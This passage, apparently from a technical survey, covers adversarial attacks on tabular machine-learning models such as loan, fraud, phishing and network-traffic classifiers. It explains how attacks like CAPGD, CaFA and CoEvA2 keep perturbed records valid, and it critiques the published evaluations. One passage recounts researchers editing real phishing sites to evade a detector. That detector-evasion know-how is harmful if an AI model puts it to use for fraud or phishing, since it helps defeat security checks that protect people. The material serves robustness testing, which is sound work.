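H is entropy, the uncertainty about a value in bits. Suppose applications are spread evenly over four ZIP codes, two in each of two states. The uncertainty about the state is 1 bit, and knowing the ZIP code removes all of it, so U is 1. The uncertainty about the ZIP code is 2 bits, and knowing the state removes 1 bit, so U is 0.5. The ZIP code is the better source, so AITEST records how often each state occurs with each ZIP code. When one column is categorical and the other is numeric, it records the range and distribution of the numbers within each category, such as salaries at each level of education.

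AITEST does not look for relations between two numerical columns. Saha and colleagues argue that developers usually remove dependent columns before training. If a lender keeps them, as in the running example, AITEST will find neither the instalment formula nor the rule that open accounts cannot exceed total accounts. Users can add their own constraints, but the published constraint language cannot express a relation between two numbers.

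Saha and colleagues used AITEST to generate 1,000 records for each of ten datasets and counted those outside the ranges in the original data. They found none for nine datasets and six for the tenth. Since AITEST had learned its ranges from the same data, this shows that it follows its constraints but doesn't show that those constraints are business rules.

### Learning rules by elimination

Sheatsley and colleagues use Valiant's algorithm, which starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each one that a real record breaks. In their example, a network record has a protocol (TCP or UDP) and a service (SSH for remote login, DNS for looking up addresses, or NTP for setting clocks). The four combinations in the data are SSH over TCP, DNS over TCP, DNS over UDP and NTP over UDP.

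Every candidate rule has the form "the protocol is P, or the service is in the set S". With two protocols and six sets of one or two services, there are 12 candidates. The four records eliminate ten, which leaves:

- the protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP;
- the protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH or DNS.

Together these forbid SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP, which is correct.

The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of features. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore cut a network traffic dataset from 41 features to 11, which lowered their model's accuracy from 77% to 70%, and a phishing website dataset from 48 features to 10. They also grouped continuous values into ranges. In the main experiments, they allowed only one value in each set because this gives the attacker the most freedom. In the example above, that restriction leaves six candidates, and the four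 records eliminate them all, so SSH over UDP would pass.

A list of rules is sound if every record it accepts is valid, and complete if it accepts every valid record. A missing rule can make the list unsound, and a spurious rule can make it incomplete. Allowing larger sets makes the list stricter, until it accepts only the records in the training data.

The algorithm learned 5,330 rules for network traffic and 1,995 for phishing. Up to 82% of the records that PGD produced broke at least one rule. Sheatsley and colleagues then repaired the invalid records with a constraint solver, which could change up to a fifth of the features. Accuracy under attack rose by up to 34%. The researchers conclude that domain constraints make models more robust.

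But they counted every record that the solver could not repair as correctly classified. On the phishing data, the solver could not repair about 40% of PGD's records, and much of the gain may therefore reflect a poorly suited attack rather than a robust model. Their own attack, which changes one feature at a time, left at most 10% of records invalid after ten steps, compared with nearly 60% for PGD. The solver could repair almost all of the invalid records from their attack.

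Sheatsley and colleagues also learned rules from the training data alone and applied them to the test data. The rules rejected 401 genuine network records (1.7%) and 14 genuine phishing records (0.45%). They suggest using such rejections to detect changes in traffic. A tester can use them as a direct measure of spurious rules. At 1.7%, a lender with 100,000 applications would exclude 1,700 real ones.

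Some of the learned rules described attackers' habits rather than how networks work. Under one rule, connections with a certain kind of error were always spread across many destinations. Nearly all of these connections came from probes, in which an attacker scans a network for available services. An attacker could also probe a single machine, but a test that enforced this rule would never include that case.

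Valiant's algorithm also assumes clean data. If a clerk mistakenly entered 12 open accounts out of 10 in a single record, the algorithm would discard the true rule that open accounts cannot exceed total accounts. CaFA, an attack covered in the next section, also mines its own rules.

### Language models checked against the data

A language model can use what it knows about loans or web addresses to propose rules, but its proposals may be wrong. The method that Zhao and colleagues published in August 2026 tests every proposal on the whole table:

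1. The model receives a description of each column, summary statistics and 100 sample rows.
2. It proposes rules in a form that software can run. An equation becomes a short Python function that marks each row true or false, an inequality becomes a list of coefficients with a bound, and a logical dependency becomes a table of permitted values.
3. Software runs each rule on every row and keeps it if no more than 0.5% of the rows it applies to break it. A dependency must also apply to at least 0.5% of the table.
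4. If a rule fails, the model receives up to 20 of the rows that broke it and can revise the rule up to three times.
5. The process runs three times for each kind of rule, and in later rounds the model sees which proposals have passed and failed. Software then removes duplicates.

Suppose a model proposes that the loan amount equals the instalment times the term. That product is the total the borrower repays, so the rule fails for every loan that charges interest. The failing rows show that the product is always too large, and more so at higher rates, which could lead the model to the amortisation formula. On a dataset of news articles, removing such counterexamples from the model's feedback cut the average number of accepted rules from 46.3 to 19.3.

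Zhao and colleagues tested the discovered rules on three datasets for which two annotators had agreed on the true rules. They copied rows that the method had not seen and changed one cell in each copy so that the copy broke exactly one true rule. Recall is the share of altered rows that the discovered rules reject. The baseline is the same language model given 200 rows in a single prompt, with no checking.

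| Kind of rule | Language model | Recall, single prompt | Recall, full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 equations (basketball) | GPT-5.6 Luna | .950 | 1.000 |
| 12 equations (basketball) | Claude Sonnet 5 | .919 | .996 |
| 17 inequalities (web addresses) | GPT-5.6 Luna | .684 | .833 |
| 17 inequalities (web addresses) | Claude Sonnet 5 | .633 | .919 |
| 13 logical dependencies (anxiety survey) | GPT-5.6 Luna | .442 | .974 |
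| 13 logical dependencies (anxiety survey) | Claude Sonnet 5 | .442 | .963 |

Most of the equations and inequalities are true by definition. For example, a player's points are the sum of the points from each kind of shot. The largest gain, on logical dependencies, is the least convincing. Eleven of the 13 "true" dependencies describe the people with the highest anxiety scores in the survey. One of them requires all such people to be aged 20 to 49, but a 55-year-old can be very anxious. Another sets a minimum caffeine intake for people in certain occupations. Only one of the 13 is true by definition, because it is a lookup table that assigns each occupation to a group.

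That lookup accounts for 861 of the 1,950 altered rows, or .442, which equals the baseline's recall with both models. The single prompt therefore appears to have found the one real rule, and the full method's gain came from patterns that an accurate record could violate.

### Broken rules in synthetic data, and the order of repair

Zhao and colleagues also used the discovered rules to check synthetic data. They trained four generators (programs that learn from a real table and produce new rows) on seven public datasets. In the datasets with equations, between 98.2% and 100% of the generated rows broke at least one equation. The corresponding figures were 2.2% to 65.9% for logical dependencies and 0% to 77.8% for inequalities. Their repair software reduced all of these rates to zero.

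The software has to repair equations before inequalities. Suppose a record has a loan of 10,500, an instalment of 332.14 and total monthly debt payments of 340. The total includes this loan's instalment, so it cannot be smaller than the instalment. If the software checks this inequality first, it finds nothing wrong. It then applies the equation, which raises the instalment to 348.75 and breaks the inequality. If it applies the equation first, it can freeze the instalment at 348.75 and then raise the total to match.

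The basketball data show the same effect. Over 36 comparisons, repairing equations first left no violations. The reverse order left some inequalities violated in 24 of the 36, with an average of 4.6% of rows violating at least one.

If equations have fixed every field in an inequality, freezing those fields leaves none to adjust. The last stage also ignores whole-number requirements, so it could leave a borrower with 9.5 open accounts. The software chooses which field of an equation to recalculate based on how well the result preserves each column's distribution. A tester should instead recalculate the field that the lender's own system calculates.

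### A missing rule admits impossible records

The zeros after repair cover only the rules that the method found, and it did not always find the same ones. Zhao and colleagues ran it on three different samples of each dataset. For the news articles, it found between 0 and 17 inequalities per run, so at least one run missed any true inequalities that exist.

Suppose a tester's list lacks the rule that open accounts cannot exceed total accounts. An attack on 1,000 records finds valid adversarial examples for 50 of them. For another 150, it finds examples that break the missing rule, and the checker accepts them. The tester reports a valid success rate of 20% when it should be 5%. A gradient attack is especially likely to exploit such a gap, because nothing stops it from breaking the missing rule.

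But anyone who knows the domain will notice this error after reading a few of the failures, because three quarters of them contain the same impossible combination. The tester can then add the missing rule and run the attack again.

### A spurious rule hides real failures

Suppose a lender has 50,000 past loans, with interest rates from 0.4% to 2.5% a month. A rule-mining program derives the rule that the rate is always at least 0.4%, and every record satisfies it. The lender then starts offering interest-free loans through a furniture shop. A customer borrows 10,000 over 36 months at 0% and owes 10,000/36, or 277.78, a month.

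This zero-rate loan is real, but the rule forbids it, so the test suite contains nothing like it. The amortisation formula gives 0/0 when the rate is zero, so the lender's software may crash or send the model a blank instalment. Even if the software handles the instalment correctly, the model may score the loan badly because its training data contained no zero rates. The tests would miss both faults. The instalment rule needs correcting too, because a checker that uses the formula as written would reject the loan even after the tester removed the limit on rates.

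A similar assumption, that oil prices are always positive, failed on 20 April 2020, when the price of US crude oil futures fell below zero for the first time. A rule based on that assumption would have fit every earlier price. According to CFTC (2021), the US derivatives regulator, the broker Interactive Brokers had not adequately configured its trading system to receive negative prices or calculate margin on them. The firm paid a $1.75 million penalty and $82.57 million in restitution.

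Spurious rules are harder to notice than missing ones. When a rule is missing, impossible records turn up among the failures, where somebody can read them. But a spurious rule keeps valid records out of the test, so nobody sees the failures they would have caused and the model looks more robust than it is.

### Why agreement with the data does not prove a rule

If 50,000 independent records contain no exception to a pattern, the true rate of exceptions is probably below 3 in 50,000, or 0.006%. (This is the usual 95% bound, about 3/n for n records.) But the bound applies only to new records from the same population. The interest-free loan came from a new product that the old records don't cover.

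The way a table's rows were selected can also make a pattern look like a rule. If the table contains only approved loans, every row will meet the lender's approval conditions, even though applicants often fail to meet them.

Some patterns hold in the data only by chance. In the anxiety survey, a dependency could pass even if it applied to only 55 of the 11,000 rows. A pattern with exceptions in 5% of cases has about a 6% chance of showing none in 55 rows (0.95^55 ≈ 0.06), so a program that tries hundreds of such patterns will accept some of them.

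A rule can also be correct even if some of the data violates it. Zhao and colleagues used a dataset of home equity credit applications in which one field gives the applicant's total number of credit accounts. In 787 rows, about 8% of those with usable data, this total was smaller than at least one of the four counts it should include. They removed these rows before looking for rules. If they had kept them, at least one of the four inequalities between the total and these counts would have failed in about 2% of rows. That is four times the limit their method allows, so the method would have rejected that inequality.

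### What an expert adds

Those 787 rows may disagree with the inequality because they contain errors, or because the credit bureau counts the total on a different basis from its parts, in which case the inequality is not a rule. The data fit both explanations, but an expert can find out which is correct.

Experts can also anticipate cases that have not happened yet. Interactive Brokers knew that oil prices could go negative and had taken steps to prepare, according to Investment Executive's *CFTC settles with firm over losses caused by negative oil prices*. It still failed to handle them, which shows why such knowledge must be built into the software and the tests.

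Review catches wrong rules only if the reviewer asks whether a truthful record could break them. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, one annotator proposed rules and the other checked whether each held for nearly all records, applied to enough of them and expressed a meaningful relation. The rule that very anxious people are aged 20 to 49 passed all three checks, even though a truthful record could break it.

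Nobody can ask that about 5,330 rules one at a time, particularly when each is a long list of alternatives. Sheatsley and colleagues instead wrote inputs that the rules should reject and checked that the rules rejected them, a test that exposes missing rules. A lender's expert could prepare a similar list and add unusual records that the rules should accept, such as an interest-free loan or a married 19-year-old, to expose spurious rules.

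If nobody has confirmed a pattern, a tester can run the attack once with the pattern enforced and once without. If the second run finds no new failures, the pattern makes little difference to that test. Any new failures are the records to show the expert first.

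## Gradient attacks with penalties and repair

Plain PGD ignores business rules, so it breaks them whenever that raises the model's loss. A tester who has the rules written down can add a penalty to the loss, which steers the attack away from invalid records, or repair the record after each step. Most of the attacks below do both.

### From a rule to a penalty

A penalty function is zero when a rule holds and grows with the size of the violation. In their 2021 work on Lending Club data, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues translated each part of their rule grammar into such a function. The usual translations are:

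| Rule | Penalty | Example | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a is at most b | max(0, a − b) | 12 open accounts out of 10 | 2 |
| a equals b | Absolute difference between a and b | Instalment of 332.14 that should be 348.75 | 16.61 |
| A and B | Sum of the two penalties | Both of the faults above | 18.61 |
| A or B | Smaller of the two penalties | Term of 45 months, where only 36 and 60 exist | 9 |

Constrained PGD, which came out of the same work, subtracts the penalties from the loss:

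L(x) = Loss(θ, x, y) − Σ penalty(x, ω),

where the sum runs over all the rules ω. The attack then climbs L instead of the model's loss alone.

For the borrower with 9 open accounts out of 10, one more open account might raise the model's loss by 0.3, and one more account in total might lower it by 0.2. The penalty is zero while the rule holds, so the attack raises open accounts and lowers the total. Once open accounts exceed the total, the penalty subtracts 1 from the slope for open accounts and adds 1 to the slope for the total. The slopes become −0.7 and +0.8, so the attack now lowers open accounts and raises the total.

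If the model's own slopes were 3 and −2, the combined slopes would be 2 and −1. The attack would then continue into invalid records, because the gain from breaking the rule is larger than the penalty. A heavier penalty would prevent this, but might also keep the attack from changing the model's answer.

The size of a penalty also depends on its units. In the table, the wrong instalment gets eight times the penalty of the two extra accounts only because the first is measured in dollars and the second in accounts. On the 0-to-2,000 scale used earlier, the instalment's penalty would shrink to 0.008.

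Equations are also hard to satisfy with gradient steps. Suppose the loan is 10,500 and the attack moves the instalment in steps of 20. The instalment goes from 332.14 to 352.14, overshoots the correct 348.75, and goes back to 332.14. Smaller steps would bring it closer but would almost never hit the exact value.

### One step with repair

Suppose one step of the attack raises the loan to 10,500, leaves the instalment at 332.14 and changes the accounts to 12 open out of a total of 10. Software can make the instalment equation hold again directly by recalculating the instalment.

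Projection can fix the account counts by moving the record to the nearest point that satisfies the rule. If distance is measured in accounts, that point is 11 open accounts out of 11, or 10 out of 10 if the total is immutable. Scaling can change the nearest point. With open accounts divided by 50 and total accounts by 100, as in the first section, changing the open accounts by one moves the record twice as far as changing the total by one. The nearest point is then 11.6 out of 11.6, which rounds to 12 out of 12.

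The software next sets the instalment to 348.75. If the model also uses the ratio of open to total accounts, the software has to calculate it after fixing both counts, or the ratio will stay at the impossible value of 1.2.

The repaired record may no longer fool the model. The attack added three open accounts, but repairing the record with the total held fixed left only one of them. So it helps to repair during the attack, as FraudBench does, rather than only at the end.

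### When the budget and the repair undo each other

The attack must also keep the record within the perturbation budget. Suppose the test allows the loan to change by up to 600 and the instalment by up to 15. A loan of 10,500 needs an instalment of 348.75, which is 16.61 above the original. If the software clips the instalment to 347.14 to meet the budget, the formula no longer holds, and recalculating it gives 348.75 again, so the software could repeat these two steps forever.

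A loan of 10,451 with an instalment of 347.12 meets both conditions, but neither operation changes the loan amount. To find this record, the software has to solve for the budget and the formula together.

Some rules are hard to project onto even without a budget. Projection works best when every point on the straight line between two valid records is also valid. The rule that open accounts cannot exceed total accounts has this property if fractions are allowed, but many other rules lack it:

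- **Alternatives:** if the term must be 36 or 60 months, an attack that starts at 36 and moves to 40 gets sent back to 36. It reaches 60 only if a single step takes it past 48.
- **Products:** open accounts equal the ratio times total accounts. Two valid records have 9 accounts open out of 10, a ratio of 0.9, and 2 out of 20, a ratio of 0.1. Halfway between them are 5.5 accounts out of 15 with a ratio of 0.5, when the ratio should be 0.37. The valid records lie on a curved surface, where finding the nearest point usually takes a search.
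- **Whole numbers:** a step from 9 to 9.3 accounts rounds back to 9. Rounding can also break a sum. If a borrower's 10 accounts are split into 3.4, 3.4 and 3.2 of three types, rounding each one leaves 9.

### CAPGD

Constrained PGD had a low success rate. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, suggested four possible reasons. Its step size followed a fixed schedule, it ignored whether the loss was improving, it did not check the rules between steps, and it always started from the original record. Their replacement, CAPGD, changes all four:

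1. It runs once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget.
2. Each move combines three quarters of the new gradient step with one quarter of the previous move, so that the attack keeps some momentum.
3. It projects the record into the budget and then recalculates every feature that a rule defines by an equation.
4. It starts with a step of twice the budget and checks progress at set points. It halves the step if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves it if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step did not shrink then.

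The repair in the third item covers only equations with one feature alone on one side, such as the instalment formula, so the penalties still have to handle inequalities. The repair comes after the projection and can push a record outside the budget, but the paper's success check tests the budget again, along with the rules and the model's output.

The algorithm as printed still has one weakness. It returns the record with the highest combined loss, which may be invalid. For example, if the attack finds a valid adversarial example at step 4 and an invalid record with a higher loss at step 7, it returns the invalid one.

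Simonetto and colleagues tested the attack on five neural networks designed for tabular data. For Lending Club, they altered only loans that the borrower had failed to repay, and moved each record a straight-line distance of at most 0.5. The table gives robust accuracy, the share of these loans that the model still classified correctly after the attack. An invalid record counts as a failed attack, so lower robust accuracy means the attack found more valid adversarial examples.

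| Network | No attack | Constrained PGD | CAPGD without repair | CAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.5% | 38.3% | 27.1% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 59.4% | 55.5% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 67.4% | 30.4% | 6.3% |

A lender who had tested the RLN network with constrained PGD would have found no weakness, but CAPGD made the network misclassify nearly every loan it had originally classified correctly.

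Constrained PGD may have had little chance of succeeding in this test. Each attack ran for ten steps, and in a run that short, the published schedule makes constrained PGD's step size shrink tenfold every time, from a tenth of the budget to a hundredth and so on. If the attack scales each gradient to length 1, it cannot use more than about 11% of its budget. Its zeros are therefore weak evidence about penalties themselves.

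Repair made a clear difference only on the loan dataset. It had almost no effect on the datasets of web addresses and hospital patients, probably because their rules are mostly inequalities and "if" rules, which leave nothing to recalculate. CAPGD still reduced TabTransformer's robust accuracy on web addresses to 10.9%, compared with 91.9% under constrained PGD.

CAPGD never fooled any of the five networks on botnet traffic. But not all of the networks were robust, since a search-based attack in the same study reduced TabNet's robust accuracy on these data from 96.1% to zero. The data come from Chernikova and Oprea's work on FENCE, an earlier attack on neural networks in constrained settings.

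CAPGD is now a standard part of other tests. FraudBench uses it as its main attack, and CAA, an attack from CAPGD's designers, combines it with a search method.

### CaFA

CAPGD requires someone to supply the rules. CaFA, a system by Ben-Tov and colleagues, mines them from the training data as denial constraints. It then attacks the model and repairs the resulting records with a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions.

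#### Mining the rules

The mining program FastADC looks for combinations of conditions that almost never occur together in two records. It allows a violation rate of up to 1%, so a few bad rows do not eliminate a good rule. To save time, Ben-Tov and colleagues restricted each condition to comparing a feature with the same feature in the other record. A mined rule therefore cannot directly compare a borrower's number of open accounts with their total number of accounts.

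Checking an altered record against every training record would be slow, so CaFA pairs each rule it keeps with a single training record. It chooses the rules by ranking them, favouring short ones with good support in the data, and keeps 5,000 by default. Suppose it pairs the rule about instalments with a loan of 10,200 that has an instalment of 338.79. The rule then rejects a loan of 10,500 with an instalment of 332.14, but accepts the same loan with an instalment of 340, although the correct figure is 348.75.

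On a dataset of bank marketing calls, the 5,000 rules accepted 88.3% of real records and rejected 75.1% of records that the researchers had deliberately broken. Valiant's algorithm, which Sheatsley and colleagues used, accepted 99.1% of the real records but rejected only 7.9% of the broken ones.

However, some of the broken records could describe real people. The researchers made the records by violating four "golden" rules, one of which requires students to be single and no older than 35. A real student who is 40 and married would break that rule.

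#### TabPGD

The attack, TabPGD, adapts PGD to different kinds of features. It lets each numerical feature change by at most one thirtieth of its range and scales the step size to that range. If the number of open accounts ranges from 0 to 50, the limit is 1.67, so the count can change by at most one. TabPGD rounds whole-number features at every step.

For categories, the attack adds up the gradients from all the steps so far and picks the category with the largest total. Suppose the totals for home ownership are 0.2 for renting, −0.5 for a mortgage and 0.4 for owning outright. It then switches the borrower from a mortgage to owning outright in one move, so the code is always valid. The limit on numerical changes does not apply to these switches.

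An extension can halve the number of changed features. It runs TabPGD repeatedly and after each run freezes the feature that contributed least to fooling the model. The resulting records are also more likely to obey the rules, presumably because changing fewer features disturbs fewer of the relations between them.

#### Repair with a solver

If a record breaks a mined rule, CaFA frees some of its features and uses the Z3 solver to find new values for them. It frees the least constrained features first and uses a binary search to find the smallest number it needs to free, up to half of the features. The solver keeps the record within the budget, which avoids the endless loop of clipping and recalculating. But it doesn't take the model's prediction into account, so the model may classify the repaired record correctly.

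The table gives results for a simple neural network on each of three datasets.

| Data | Attack | Misclassified | Obeys the mined rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | Constrained PGD | 99.4% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Phishing websites | CaFA before the solver | 94.0% | 49.6% | 47.4% |
| Phishing websites | CaFA after the solver | 63.5% | 93.3% | 58.5% |
| Bank marketing | Constrained PGD | 100% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
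| Bank marketing | CaFA before the solver | 78.1% | 16.2% | 16.0% |
| Bank marketing | CaFA after the solver | 44.7% | 66.4% | 27.3% |
| US census | Constrained PGD | 100% | 25.5% | 25.4% |
| US census | CaFA before the solver | 87.5% | 20.8% | 20.4% |
| US census | CaFA after the solver | 65.2% | 61.7% | 32.4% |

After the solver repaired CaFA's records, the model classified many of them correctly again, but the share that were both misclassified and compliant still rose. Repair was not enough for plain PGD. On the phishing websites dataset, only 2.3% of its repaired records met both conditions.

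The "misclassified" column includes records that the network already got wrong before the attack, which made up 11% of the bank records. Constrained PGD ran with a budget of 100, effectively no limit, and a weight of only 0.1 on the penalties. Ben-Tov and colleagues say they chose settings to maximise compliant misclassifications, but these settings did little to keep the attack near valid records.

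A third of the bank records still broke at least one mined rule after the repair. Some of the original records already broke a rule, and in other cases the solver may have found no solution within its limits. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses CaFA for its tests on tabular data, but its claim that CaFA ensures valid inputs is too strong given these violations.

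CaFA also casts doubt on Sheatsley and colleagues' conclusion that constraints make models more robust. Their attacks on phishing data succeeded at most 60% of the time, but CaFA, using rules from the same algorithm, produced compliant, misclassified records 87.6% of the time.

#### Building the altered websites

Ben-Tov and colleagues also took 11 real phishing websites and tried to edit each one to match the attack's output. In one case, matching the output required a web address with one more character and one fewer digit, and a function that sends email. They put the function in code that never runs. The page looked and worked as before, and the detector no longer flagged it as phishing.

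They managed this for up to about 55% of the sites. But the mined rules did not help, since the version of the attack that only kept the number of changes small did at least as well. The rules captured crude relations, such as that an address cannot contain more digits than characters, but missed subtler ones between the percentages of different kinds of link. When the solver repaired records to fit the mined rules, it sometimes broke the real ones.

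### Penalties that adjust themselves

A fixed penalty weight can be too weak for one record and too strong for another. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the weights during the attack using the augmented Lagrangian, a standard optimisation method.

Let v be the amount by which a record exceeds a limit, so v is 2 for 12 open accounts out of 10 and −1 for 9 out of 10. The attack looks for the smallest change that fools the model and keeps v at or below zero. For each rule it adds to its objective

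λζ + ½ρζ², where ζ = max(v, −λ/ρ).

The attack minimises the whole objective, so these terms act as a penalty. The multiplier λ starts near zero, and the attack adds ρζ to it after each step. ρ starts at 1. The attack checks the rule at regular intervals and increases ρ if the rule is still broken.

When the record has 12 accounts out of 10, the penalty's slope is λ + ρv, which starts at about 2. If the model's slope in the other direction is 3, the record stays invalid. The update then raises λ to 2 and the penalty's slope to 4, so the record starts moving back. If it reaches 9 out of 10, λ falls from 2 to 1 and then to 0, and the rule stops influencing the attack. In constrained PGD, the penalty's slope would have stayed at 1 throughout.

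Fooling the model is also a condition with its own multiplier. Any condition that currently fails gains weight, so the tester does not have to balance the conditions by hand.

The paper has two versions of the attack, whose names differ only in the case of the last letter. CAPX looks for one change that works on every record, and CAPx finds a separate change for each record. On Lending Club, CAPX succeeded on only 2.9% of test loans, but two older methods of the same kind succeeded on none.

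The instalment formula makes a universal change difficult. Adding 500 to a loan at 1% a month raises the instalment by 16.61 if the term is 36 months and by 11.12 if it is 60 months, so no single pair of changes to the loan amount and instalment suits both loans.

CAPx does not have this problem, and it produced valid adversarial examples for 45.2% of the loans. PGD produced none. MoEvA2, a search method, reached 19.4% with the same number of rounds as CAPx. With the same extra rounds for both methods, CAPx reached 56.6% and MoEvA2, which also used a larger search, reached 69.4%. The larger search took about six times as long per round as CAPx.

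Nishad and colleagues also report a success rate of 91.2% on sensor data from a water treatment plant, but "valid" is a weaker claim there. The only rule was a linear one learned from normal readings, and its limit was one standard deviation above the average. If the readings are normally distributed, about 16% of genuine ones would break it.

### Refinement with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove noise from data. It can move a distorted loan record step by step towards records like those in its training data. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues, 2025) uses this to repair records in an attack called CARDIFF. The attack alternates between several PGD steps, which change the record to fool the model under attack, and several denoising steps, which move the record back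 towards the training data.

Denoising alone would produce plausible records that still have slightly wrong instalments. After each denoising step, CARDIFF therefore also moves the record in the direction that most quickly reduces

Φ(x) = c₁(x)² + c₂(x)² + … + c₆(x)²,

where each c is the violation of one of six Lending Club rules. The length of this extra move depends mainly on how far the denoiser's target lies in the same direction. If the target lies the opposite way, the simplest version of the formula gives a negative length, which would make the violation worse.

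CARDIFF needs rules with gradients, so a tester would have to approximate "if" rules and whole numbers with smooth functions. The method can also fail if PGD has moved the record too far from ordinary data for the denoiser to bring it back.

### Success and remaining violations

The table lists results for the two newer methods and the older ones on Lending Club data. The first four rows come from one experiment by Dogoulis and colleagues, and the last two come from Nishad and colleagues, who used a different network.

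| Attack | Success against the model | Remaining violation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6% robust accuracy | Average Φ of 29.9 |
| Constrained PGD | 51.4% robust accuracy | Average Φ of 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8% robust accuracy | Average Φ of 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8% robust accuracy | Average Φ of 1.8 |
| CAPX, one change for all loans | 2.9% valid success rate | None in the successes |
| CAPx, one change per loan | 45.2% valid success rate | None in the successes |

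CAPGD fooled the model most often in the first experiment but had by far the largest average violation, even though it recalculates equations. A few records can dominate this average because Φ squares each violation. If one record in a hundred broke a rule by 126 units and the other 99 were valid, the average would be about 158. A low average shows that the records are close to obeying the rules, but not how many of them do, so every one of CARDIFF's records could be slightly invalid.

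The robust accuracies in that experiment probably count invalid records as successful attacks. PGD almost never produces a valid Lending Club record, so if invalid records had counted as failures, PGD should barely have reduced the model's accuracy. The accuracy on unaltered loans would then be close to the 46.6% measured under PGD, but accuracy was higher than that even under constrained PGD, at 51.4%.

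The figures for CAPX and CAPx count only valid adversarial examples, as do CAPGD's results from 2024. CAPGD found valid adversarial examples for about 16% of the loans that the STG network had classified correctly, and for more than 99% with RLN. The 45.2% for CAPx falls between the two, but the budgets also differed (0.4 for CAPx and 0.5 for CAPGD). It is unclear whether CAPx is better or worse than CAPGD on loans, because the choice of network alone can change the result by more than 80 percentage points.

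## Evolutionary search and constraint solvers

CAPGD and the other gradient attacks need a model whose score changes smoothly with the input. The overdraft model at BGL BNP Paribas is a random forest. Its score is constant between the thresholds in its trees, so the gradient there is zero and PGD does not change the input.

Some rules, such as one that allows only loan terms of 36 or 60 months, have no useful gradient. A tester may also be able to run the lender's code for calculating features but not differentiate it. An evolutionary search avoids both problems because it only has to run the model and the rules on complete records and compare the results. A constraint solver instead treats the model and the rules as one set of conditions and looks for a record that meets them all.

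### CoEvA2

Ghamizi and colleagues built an evolutionary search called CoEvA2 for the bank's forest. It needs the model's probabilities and a list of the features, but nothing from inside the model. For each rejected overdraft request, it works as follows:

1. **Population.** It makes 40 candidates from the request and gives the 16 mutable features random values within their bounds and permitted categories. The other 30 features never change.
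2. **Selection.** It gives each candidate a fitness score, where lower is better. It then compares candidates two at a time and keeps the better one, which leaves 20.
3. **Crossover.** It pairs up the survivors and combines their features to make 20 offspring.
4. **Mutation.** It changes each mutable feature of an offspring with a probability of 1/16, or one feature per offspring on average.
5. **Repetition.** It repeats steps 2 to 4 for 10,000 generations and returns the records in the last one that obey the rules.

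The search can keep invalid records as intermediate steps. Suppose a mutation lowers the loan in the running example to 9,900 but leaves the instalment at 332.14. If the search deleted this record immediately, it could reach the valid record for a 9,900 loan only by changing both fields correctly at the same time. Keeping the record lets a later mutation correct the instalment.

The fitness score has four parts:

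fitness = 2·f₁ + 1·f₂ + 100·f₃ + 1,000·f₄.

- f₁ is the model's probability for the correct answer, which here is rejection.
- f₂ is the straight-line distance from the original request.
- f₃ is 1 divided by the amount requested, so a larger overdraft scores better.
- f₄ is the average penalty for broken rules, after scaling.

The weights follow the bank's priorities, with validity first and the amount at risk second. An average penalty of 0.01 adds 10 to the score, while a complete change in the model's answer subtracts at most 2.

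A weight's effect also depends on the units. If f₃ uses currency units, raising the request from 1,000 to any larger sum improves the score by less than 0.1. If it uses amounts scaled to between 0 and 1, going from 0.1 to 0.2 improves the score by 500. The scaled version fits the results below better, because the amount strongly affected the search.

### What happens when a part is missing

To test the fitness score, Ghamizi and colleagues randomly drew 4,000 of the 19,274 test requests that the model had correctly rejected. They ran the search with all four parts of the score and with some parts removed. The table shows the share of starting requests for which each version found each kind of record.

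| Version | Valid | Accepted by the model | Valid and accepted | Valid, accepted and over 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four parts | 58.9% | 27.1% | 17.2% | 8.45% |
| Validity only | 0.00% | 57.15% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Without distance | 0.00% | 31.18% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Without amount | 100.00% | 18.79% | 18.79% | 0.00% |

The attack succeeded on 8.45% of the starting requests, or about 340. The paper also reports more than 13,000 valid adversarial examples, but that is close to 40 per successful request, and 40 is the size of the search population. Many of these examples are probably small variations on one another, so the number of successful starting requests is a better guide to the bank's risk.

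The 8.45% also depends on the minimum of 1,000 currency units, which is not a condition of validity. Without that minimum, the full search succeeded on 17.2% of requests. A tester who only wants valid failures would do slightly better by dropping the amount from the score, which raises the success rate to 18.79%.

More surprisingly, the search that aimed only for validity never found a valid record. The distance between its records and the originals ranged from 0.2 to more than 1,000. Ghamizi and colleagues suggest that limiting this distance keeps the search in a region where valid records are easier to find.

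The running example shows why this is plausible. The original loan satisfies every rule, and combining two loans close to it causes only small violations. Suppose crossover takes the amount from a loan of 9,900 and the instalment from a loan of 10,100. The instalment is then 335.46 when it should be 328.82, an error of 6.64. If the parents are loans of 5,000 and 30,000, the same exchange produces an error of about 830. Mutation is much more likely to correct the small error, especially when several rules share the same fields and correcting one violation can cause another.

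Adding the rules to an existing attack did not work. Ghamizi and colleagues modified the tree attack to leave immutable features unchanged, check bounds and update dependent features. The modified attack produced valid records for 0.20% of the requests and accepted records for 25.85%, but no record was both valid and accepted.

### Twenty-four days

CoEvA2 took about 24 days to process 4,000 requests on roughly six processor cores, or almost nine minutes per request. Most of that time may have been unnecessary. In the successful runs, the population met the rules after about 100 generations and reached the bank's maximum overdraft within 200. The average probability of rejection then settled at around 0.35, just below the threshold.

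If every run had stopped after 200 generations, the whole test would have taken about 12 hours. Some requests might need longer, since these figures are averages over the successes. A tester could run a short search on every request and then a long one on those close to succeeding.

The researchers ran the search once per request. Because it relies on random changes, a second run might succeed where the first failed, so 8.45% is a lower bound on the share of requests with a valid adversarial example.

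### MoEvA2

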